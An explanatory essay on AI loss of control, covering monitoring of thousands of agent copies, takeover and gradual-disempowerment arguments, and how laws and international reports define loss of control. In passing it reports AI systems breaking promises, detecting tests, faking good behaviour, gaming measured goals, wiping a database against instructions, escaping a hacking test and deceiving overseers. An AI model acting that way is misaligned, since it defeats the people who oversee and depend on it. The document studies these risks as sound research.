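Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies this scenario at the research organisation Forethought, suggests that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be behind the biggest innovations. By comparison, he suggests, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system as good as those researchers.

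It isn't obvious whether 30,000 copies of an AI model are one system or 30,000. They have the same weights, and so the same abilities and any faults from training, but each works on its own task and may have no information about the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether one AI system would gain a lead over the rest, and neither position quite fits this case.

Copies of an AI model are riskier than an equal number of people because they share the same faults. Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's 30,000 employees would help with a fraud. Some of the other 29,700 might report it. If every employee had the same character, there might be nobody to report it. In practice, copies of the same model can still behave somewhat differently. The later version of o3 broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs and kept it in the rest.

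Whether copies would act together also depends on their goals. If each copy aims for a high score on its own work, the copies have no particular reason to help one another, but if they all aim for the same change in the world, any copy's success serves the others' goal too. In 2014, Bostrom described groups with such a shared goal as "superorganisms", whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. Such a group could therefore become a single power without one machine in charge of the rest.

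The number of agents also affects how people keep control. Anthropic reported that an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens. In August the monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for another automated review, and people see about 50 of them. AI therefore does nearly all the supervising, which may be the only practical way to supervise so many agents.

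### Yudkowsky and Soares against MacAskill

Yudkowsky restated the case for a trained machine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky had founded. The title is their conclusion, and they mean it literally. They argue that:

- Companies grow AI models instead of designing them, so nobody understands what a model will want.
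- Training for one thing tends to produce a taste for something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception and sweeteners with no calories.
- A superintelligence with strange tastes could nearly always satisfy them better with the resources that people need to live.
- Engineers get only one real attempt, because a superintelligence that turns out badly won't let them try again.

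They want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI, enforced by monitoring advanced chips. Their argument has changed less than the technology has. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter already argued that an AI could end up with strange goals and that people would have only one attempt to get it right. The book attributes those goals to training rather than to a programmer's mistake, and its argument doesn't depend on a program that rewrites its own code.

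The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, takes the danger seriously but found the book disappointing. In a review that September, he objected that evolution is a poor comparison for AI development, because developers can to some extent look inside their systems, foresee new conditions and deliberately test the systems in them, none of which happens in evolution.

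MacAskill also thought that the book confuses imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment. A system with somewhat wrong goals might still prefer a deal to a war. Suppose a deal would guarantee it a tenth of the world's resources, while a war would give it a one-in-five chance of getting all of them and otherwise nothing. If its satisfaction is proportional to its resources, it chooses war, because the expected value is 0.2 rather than 0.1. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, the deal is worth about 0.32 and the war 0.2, so it takes the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers don't know how to instil this kind of caution reliably either.

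His other main objection was that the book assumes a sudden jump in ability. If progress is gradual, he argued, researchers can learn from each model's failures and use it to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares address this in the book by distinguishing the time before an AI system could defeat humanity from the time after. They argue that however gradually systems improve, all testing happens before that point, and the result that matters comes after it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't retrieve if something breaks after launch.

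The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Some models suspect when they are being tested, which is a reason to think that the line Yudkowsky and Soares describe is real, because how a model behaves before that line may be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. But Højmark and colleagues did learn from a weaker system, in the way MacAskill had in mind. They found an unintended goal growing during training in a model far too weak to take over anything, and they measured it without relying on the model's own account.

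MacAskill has the better argument against the certainty in the book's title. Several steps in the book's argument are plausible but not close to certain, and the book offers analogies where it would need measurements. However, his case for gradual learning depends on researchers having time to learn between models, and they will have less time at a company that hands more of its research to AI to go faster.

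## How did gradual loss of control become a catastrophic risk in its own right?

Wiener had warned of machines that act too fast for people to correct, and the passage that Joy reprinted described a dependence on machines that would be too harmful to end. But people had repaired the failures they had seen, such as the market crash of May 2010. To show that gradual loss of control could be catastrophic, researchers had to explain why a whole society would fail to repair it. Several tried between 2019 and 2025, and their explanations differ.

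### Goals that are easy to measure

In the blog post *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that failure would probably be more ordinary than a malicious AI system suddenly overpowering everyone. In one of his examples, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't use this method, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's real control over resources.

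Machine learning uses trial and error on an enormous scale to find whatever scores well on a given measure. It makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure but helps much less with goals they can't. For example, a city might reward an AI system for reducing reported burglaries, and the system might make burglaries harder to report. If the city added a survey of victims, the system might learn which residents to leave out of it. Christiano expected people to correct such problems for a while by improving their measures. Eventually, he thought, improving the measures would become too complex for human reasoning, and people would leave that to trial and error as well.

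Schools that teach to the test already have this problem. They cope partly because parents notice and partly because teachers have a limited number of ways to raise scores. Machine learning will plausibly make the problem much worse, but Christiano didn't measure how much or how quickly.

The other half of his post, in which training accidentally produces systems that seek influence for themselves and society breaks down suddenly, is closer to the picture of a system that escapes. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that readers would think no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that machines would end up with military power, but he thought people would already have lost earlier, when they could no longer steer. He added that the gradual phase might look brief from outside, perhaps about a year. "Gradual" in his account therefore describes how people lose control, and they might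 still have very little time to notice.

Christiano was also describing what would happen if people failed to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. He thought people would probably succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he said people couldn't take the work back because they would have no other way to get it done, and the systems doing it would be strong enough to stop them. By then, almost all the agents "doing anything in the world" would be machines with no goal of reversing the change.

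### Companies that no longer need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more weight on competition. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, told several versions of a story about a "production web", which goes roughly like this:

1. Companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't buy it fall behind.
2. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries trade mostly with each other, because human partners are slow.
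3. Consumers get a flood of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that the companies do any harm.
4. Regulators can't follow the transactions. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries without them.
5. People realise that the companies are using up land, water and air that humans need, but by then they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, the banks automate to keep up instead of losing the business. Both end the same way as the first. Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, any company that slows down loses its place to one that doesn't, so correcting a single company achieves little.

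In Christiano's account, people fail to repair the damage because they can no longer understand what is going wrong, whereas in Critch's they may understand it perfectly well but nobody can stop it alone.

Some readers objected that a company whose software really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and produce just as cheaply. Shareholders need air too, so it isn't clear why such a company would use it up. Critch's companies do so partly because training produced their real objectives, which are opaque and which nobody chose. His story therefore combines competition with misalignment. It explains well how competition could spread badly aligned systems and keep people from withdrawing them, but it is much weaker evidence that well-aligned companies would also use up the air. Companies do sometimes pollute air that their own shareholders breathe, however.

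### Many small harms

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and this definition made slow disasters easy to overlook. Ord had written in 2020 that such a catastrophe is a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh (2024) quoted this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and proposed an alternative to the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

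Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have wrecked public debate, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but perhaps not all of them at once.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about extinction a way to discuss the same risk. However, either collapse or loss of control could happen without the other. For example, a country could collapse while its officials still had full control of their software.

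### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how people could lose control while society keeps running, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They began by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they thought a less visible reason might matter more. These systems have always depended on people, so they couldn't neglect people too badly without harming themselves.

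| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and spend their wages on what it produces | Most work, and many decisions about investment and purchases |
| State | They pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the police and army | The tax base, administration and security |
| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | Writing, selecting and spreading ideas |

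In the United States, workers' pay has been around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. A customer can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers want to earn money and the customer has earned some too. If machines do the work, that money no longer goes to workers by default.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human workers or close human oversight to lose to those that don't. The shift away from human workers can start before AI is ready to replace them. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has little reason to train as a translator, and the resulting shortage of translators gives clients another reason to use AI. In a simple model the researchers present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, we could predict very little from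 a few years of rising wages.

Their main comparison for states is with countries that live off oil. A government with oil money has less need for educated, contented taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Even dictators have needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army of machines would remove that limit.

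Cultures have also had a limit, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example, the moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of text could get other companies' models to imitate it.

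The theory is right that people gain power when others depend on them, but only if they can withhold what they provide. Slave-owning societies depended heavily on slaves and treated them terribly. Good institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. We can therefore reasonably expect citizens to become weaker once states don't need them, but not every state would necessarily turn against them.

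### How one failure spreads

We normally expect one part of society to correct another, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can spread harm from one part to another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes.

Remedies can move the problem instead of solving it. If wages disappear, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it. If the government later became corrupt or cruel, they could not pressure it by withholding taxes or going on strike. This point is probably the most useful part of the theory, because many people would suggest a universal income first.

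Prosperity could hide a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. For example, if landowners hold 80 per cent of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 per cent, then after 36 years the landowners will be over 40 per cent richer but own only half of the total. If land and energy are scarce, such a group may eventually be priced out of both, as Moravec had warned.

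### Authority without control

People can lose control without losing any formal authority. In a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system decides claims and ten human reviewers may overrule any decision. Each reviewer spends five minutes on a decision and works eight hours a day, so the team can check 960 decisions a day. At first the system makes 900 decisions a day, and the reviewers check them all. Later it makes 20,000 a day, and they can check only 4.8 per cent.

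The reviewers still have every power they had before. But to check every decision, they would have to limit themselves to about 14 seconds on each, or the agency would need 209 reviewers instead of ten.

How much control the reviewers have left depends on the kind of mistake. If one decision in 100 is wrong and they choose cases at random, they will come across about ten of the day's 200 mistakes, which is enough to notice a pattern and have the software corrected. But they would miss a single disastrous decision about 95% of the time. They may also miss a mistake in a case they do review if recognising it takes more than five minutes or if they rely on the system's own summary.

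Sampling can therefore keep people in control of the agency as long as someone can change or withdraw the system. If the agency dismissed its caseworkers years ago, withdrawing the system would leave the ten reviewers to decide 960 claims a day by hand, and the other 19,040 claimants would get no answer. People at Anthropic check a far smaller share of the flagged transcripts than these reviewers check of the claims.

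Checking every decision isn't always enough either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each have a system that detects incoming attacks, and officials must approve any retaliation. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. The officials, who have full authority over the decision but no independent source of information, follow their instructions, and the war kills everyone.

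*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a reason why institutions would let this happen. Once machines decide quickly, human deliberation seems too slow, so managers remove it. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the machines, which makes further delegation look even more sensible. This part of the argument is convincing, but the conclusion that the loss becomes irreversible is too quick, because agencies can retrain staff if they are willing to accept several bad years.

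### Would aligned systems prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagrees with much of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the convincing versions of the theory either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power.

Davidson considers the people who run the leading countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen. If alignment works, each can have a truthful adviser far cleverer than any human. The adviser would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and it is hard to see why they would then carry on.

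Defenders of the theory reply that it matters whom an AI system is aligned with. A finance ministry would probably train its systems to serve the ministry, which isn't the same as serving the minister, let alone the public. Davidson answers that the people in charge would foresee this and change the systems' goals.

Honest advice can also lead everyone to a bad result. Suppose two rival companies each earn 3 if both keep people in charge, and 2 if both automate everything. If only one automates, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. A truthful adviser will tell each company to automate, whatever its rival does, and both will earn 2 instead of 3. They need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. Davidson expects such an agreement to be fairly easy to reach, because there would be few parties, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate.

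In a discussion of Zvi's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors said the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states, or they might invent more sophisticated ways to commit themselves to threats. The co-author wasn't certain, and there is no good evidence yet.

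Davidson also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long, an objection Shulman had already made to Christiano. People could set millions of fast AI workers to improving alignment. The workers would either be aligned enough to finish the job or misaligned enough to sabotage it, and in the second case the danger is the familiar one of AI that seeks power. Davidson then built a version of the theory that survives this objection, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty AI companies compete for customers who increasingly prefer flattering systems that play down the risks. Truthful AI exists, but only a shrinking minority wants it.

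David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, has conceded that gradual disempowerment is "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem", and thinks it is much less ready for researchers to work on. Davidson has shown that well-aligned AI would remove much of the risk, but only if people choose to use it and their rivals can be held to agreements.

He also objects to treating every handover as a loss. An aligned system might make much better decisions than people, just as adults make better decisions than a ten-year-old. The objection is fair as long as people can still take the decisions back.

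### Buying or voting a way back

Davidson's best economic point is that income has to go to somebody. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The owners' AI advisers can invest it well, and governments can tax any income that machines keep. He sees no competitive reason for machines to own property, since a person can let an AI system make money without supervising it.

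This is a strong reply to the idea that humanity as a whole would become poor, but it offers most people little reassurance. Many own almost nothing, and property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in this future they couldn't.

Owners can also lose their position without anyone taking their property. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth. He also mentioned kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. The aristocracy is the better comparison, because the decline of monarchy was partly a series of violent takeovers, in which Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed.

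Voters could also lose influence even if elections continued. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law was. The government would have less to lose by ignoring voters, and security systems might stop protests before they started. In one version of Critch's story, governments could close the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depended on them. A country that limited AI might also become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so Kulveit and colleagues think restrictions need international agreement.

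Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these scenarios leave out too much of how societies behave. He argues that in Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could similarly cause political upheaval before the most powerful systems exist, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

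The criticism fits Kasirzadeh well, because in her account, resisting surveillance leads to more of it. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and organise, and explain why they might fail. Jedlička has good grounds for doubting that the decline would be smooth, but a decline with conflict could still end badly, and the conflict could make it worse. If police went on strike, for example, the government would have a new reason to replace them with robots.

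Davidson also asks whether most of the work can wait if the problem develops slowly, since people will understand it better later and will have better AI to help them. That depends on whether their understanding grows faster than their dependence on AI. The benefits agency, for example, would find it much easier to keep some caseworkers than to rebuild the profession after they had all left.

### Is it just inequality?

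Rich people already have far more influence than poor people, but they still need other people's work, and the poor can strike, vote or refuse to enlist. Kulveit's theory is about a world where that bargaining power has gone. Control could then rest with a few hundred owners and officials, as Davidson expects, or with nobody.

One way to tell these outcomes apart is to see what happens when a new leader takes over. If policy changes, somebody was in control, and the argument is about who should be. If each new chief executive has to do what the last one did, because anyone who slows down loses the company, the job no longer gives its holder much control. Most real cases will fall somewhere in between.

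Davidson is probably right that extreme concentration of power is the more likely result, since the people at the top would have the means and the motive to protect themselves. However, he accepts that they could gain this power without plotting, just by letting markets and competition run while everyone else lost influence.

The difference may not matter much to everyone else. A person ruled by forty trillionaires whom nobody can remove has lost control of the systems that govern their life, as Hibbard argued in 2010. But the remedies differ, because breaking up companies might help if a few people have too much power and could make things worse if the cause is competition between companies.

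### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures are useful, but most measure how much people have delegated rather than how much control they have lost. Labour's share, for example, would also fall if everyone retired on dividends and kept full control.

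Researchers don't yet agree on what they are trying to measure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with small disruptions followed by a final trigger. But its model follows workers who lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford to live, which is closer to Kulveit's theory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment, even for military systems alone. With such a framework, researchers might detect disempowerment by following the same institutions over many years.

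*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low human influence from a permanent loss of it. It rates human influence from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where their influence is strong. A low score describes one point in time, and the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring their influence. Any score depends on a judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and an average could hide the fact that a few people have nearly all of it.

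Studies of individual users can't settle the matter alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, warns that deferring to an AI system isn't in itself a sign of disempowerment. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost control either. It connects individual use to the larger theory through teams of people and AI. If such teams outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still do part of it.

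Trying to reverse a delegation would give more direct evidence. The benefits agency could switch off its system for one week every year and measure the share of claims its staff managed to decide. If that share fell from 90 per cent to 5 per cent over a decade, dependence would have grown, regardless of the reviewers' legal powers. If it stayed high, or if agencies regularly withdrew bad systems with tolerable disruption, that would count against the theory.

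Without such evidence, estimates of the risk are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk in the 2030s. Davidson guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI were about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because only Davidson's assumes that people have solved alignment.

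## How do governments and international reports define loss of control now?

A Californian law, an EU code and several international reports now use the term "loss of control", but with different meanings. Most of their definitions are aimed at a system that works against its overseers. Small differences in wording determine whether they also cover a system that people can't do without.

### Active and passive loss

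The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the best-known definition of loss of control. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Control here means the ability to oversee a system and adjust or stop it when it behaves in unwanted ways.

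The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In active loss of control, a system undermines its overseers, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed it to do this, or it may be misaligned. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight. The system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust it so much that they don't check them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

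Both active and passive loss of control can be sudden or gradual. A system could undermine its overseers over many years, and a government could hand over its air defences to a system in a day. Most accounts of gradual loss of control, though, describe the passive kind. In 2025 Bengio's team acknowledged that passive loss had received particularly little study, but spent most of their section on the subject discussing active loss.

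The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the definition of loss of control to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 definition required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Suppose a city knows how to replace the AI that runs its water supply, but the work would take ten years and most of its budget. This situation meets the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one, because the city has a clear path to regaining control.

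The new wording therefore fits dependence on AI better than the old one. But the 2026 edition moved passive loss into a footnote that refers readers to a separate section on human autonomy. In one study cited there, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In another, an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both studies are good evidence of how individuals come to rely on AI, but neither shows whether a whole hospital could go back to working without it.

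By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) kept the phrase "no clear path" but expressly included "passively ceding control". In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recognised both kinds of loss of control but examined only AI systems that seek power, partly because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is true, but it isn't a reason to leave out unpredictable systems that are hard to withdraw because nobody remembers how to do their jobs.

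The United Nations has its own scientific panel, with 40 members and Bengio as one of its two chairs. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel warned that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act. It did not define loss of control alongside the warning. All its reasons concerned active loss of control, such as systems that fake good behaviour or notice when they are being tested.

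The panel also used "control" in another sense, writing that countries that rely on foreign models may lose "practical control" over "standards, safeguards and local fit". In this sense, control passes to other people. For example, if a foreign supplier withdraws a model that a health ministry uses, the ministry loses control of its own service, even though the supplier still controls the model.

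The panel came closest to discussing passive loss of control in its remarks on human oversight. It observed that adding a human reviewer, even at every step, doesn't automatically improve results, and that nobody had yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement. It wanted clear expectations about when people should intervene and whether they can reverse what an AI agent has done. These are the right things to measure, but the panel's job is to inform governments, not direct them. Its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

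### What companies must do

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, both from 2025, create duties, mostly for the companies that develop the most advanced models. SB 53 is a law, while the code is a voluntary way for these companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the law firm BCLP have summarised the code's duties, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53.

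| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that sign it and provide the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before release | Assess four risks, including loss of control, reduce them to an acceptable level, and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a transparency report, which for large developers includes their assessments of catastrophic risk |
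| After an incident | Report within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

In the EU code, loss of control means the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. This definition is broad because it doesn't require the harm to be large or hard to reverse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything. This could count as loss of control under the EU code, but it wouldn't under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people could easily regain control of the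 system.

The rest of the EU definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists possible sources of such risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. All of these are properties of the model or things it does. The list doesn't mention competition, misplaced trust or the loss of human skills. It doesn't rule out passive loss, since it covers only possible sources, but a company that follows it will probably test only its model. The company is also badly placed to do more, because it can check whether a model resists being shut down but can't know how many experienced staff a customer will dismiss two years later.

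SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, falls in share prices don't count towards the $1 billion, so a repeat of the May 2010 stock market crash wouldn't qualify.

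US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that defines loss of control much more broadly. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition covers a system that acts contrary to its instructions or beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this might include many ordinary software faults. It would still not cover a system that does exactly what people ask while they forget how to manage without it.

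### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The two OpenAI models that broke out of a hacking test in July 2026 would not fall into the loss-of-control category unless somebody was hurt.

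Another of the four kinds requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This exception is sensible because it gives the state a warning before anyone dies. The law does not require a similar warning about dependence, such as a report that a customer can no longer operate without the model.

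The words "single incident" also make it unclear whether slow harm counts. Suppose a system wrongly stops payments to seriously ill people, and two of them die each week as a result. After a year, 104 people have died, but a developer could argue that no single incident killed more than two. A court might instead treat the underlying fault as one incident.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. This requirement does not include the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

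### The benefits agency

The hypothetical benefits agency from the discussion of gradual disempowerment shows how much the wording of a definition matters. Suppose the agency's AI system runs on one of the most advanced models and has never deceived or resisted anyone. Without it, the ten remaining reviewers could decide only 960 of each day's 20,000 claims.

In one version of the case, the supplier can still correct the system when officials find a fault. In the other, the system has begun to refuse valid claims, and neither the agency nor the supplier can find out why or stop the refusals without switching the system off.

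| Text | The supplier can correct the system | Nobody can correct the system |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | No, because the agency has a clear path: hire and train caseworkers |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Yes on the wording, if recovery is extremely costly, but the section on loss of control sets passive loss aside |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No | No, for the same reason as in the 2025 report, although it includes passive loss |
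| UN panel, 2026 | No definition to apply | No definition to apply |
| EU code | Arguably, because officials can't shut the model down in practice | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | Perhaps, if somebody dies or is injured |

Most of the texts exclude the first version, which seems right because people still control a system they can repair. But the agency could move from the first version to the second without any event that must be reported. Each dismissal of a caseworker is legal, and the payments arrive on time until the system fails.

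SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a federal benefits agency could create a risk that the law doesn't cover.

The EU code covers the second version best because it defines loss of control by what people can no longer do. The international definitions describe AI systems that "operate outside" control, which suggests a machine that has escaped. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The agency is a good example because its software has no more power than before, but nobody can now make the agency pay people what they are owed.

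Even so, the EU code's duties fall on the company that provides the model. The code would not cover the agency or the people who decided to run the service without a reserve of trained staff.

### Grading severity and reversibility

A yes-or-no definition either puts the agency in the same category as a takeover by machines or leaves it out. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed three grades instead. They rate each case by severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

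- A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

To develop the scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used to measure both severity and persistence. They converted the damage into a score:

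score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Every tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. Bounded loss of control begins at 62 points, or about $1.4 billion in damage, a dollar figure based on a US government threshold for national emergencies. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would do about $30 billion of damage, so none counted as a deviation.

The grade for the agency case depends on whose losses are counted. Training 200 caseworkers for a year at $100,000 each would cost $20 million, which scores 50 and makes the case a deviation. But over 250 working days, about 4.8 million claims would go unanswered. If each unanswered claim cost the claimant $500 in debts and late rent, the total would be about $2.4 billion, which scores 64 and makes the case a bounded loss of control.

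The larger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate to rate both severity and persistence. A case that does modest harm but is very hard to reverse therefore can't score differently on the two, although the separate ratings were meant to show that difference. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain, so they didn't design the scale for cases like the agency.

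Other proposals classify loss of control more directly by whether people can recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its categories on the 2026 report's distinction between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible", but applies them only to catastrophic cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale that reaches Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and people have few ways to contain large-scale harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which is a good reason to include lower levels that officials can recognise early.

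Time would probably be a better measure of persistence than money, because one agency might be able to restore its service by hand within a week while another would need a year, even if neither has yet made a costly mistake.

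## Which judgements of 2009 have held up by 2026?

The AAAI panel met long before anyone wrote an official definition of loss of control, and it gave no dates or probabilities, so its judgements are hard to assess. They include forecasts, worries about what might happen, and advice. Three of the judgements in the table, on impersonation, lost jobs and opacity, reached the public through journalists rather than the interim report.

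| What the panel or its members thought in 2009 | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals might exploit AI, for instance to impersonate people | Fraudsters use cloned voices, and losses to online crime are rising fast | Came true |
| Machines might choose targets or advise on them | Armies use AI to propose targets, and have made some lethal attacks without a human decision | Came true |
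| AI might take people's jobs | Fewer young people work in the most exposed occupations, but some studies find no wider effect | Partly true so far |
| AI systems would soon be too opaque to understand | Developers can't reliably explain or predict what their models do | Came true |
| Research on verifying behaviour would be valuable | OpenAI discovered serious misbehaviour by its models months late | Good advice, but the problem is unsolved |
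| Progress was "relatively graceful", so there was no urgency | Several advances took experts by surprise | Failed as a guide to the future |
| An intelligence explosion was doubtful | None has happened, but companies are trying to automate AI research | Untested |
| Large-scale loss of control was unlikely | None has happened, but there have been smaller failures | Untested |
| Researchers should reassure the public | The public is worried, and so are many researchers | Poor advice |

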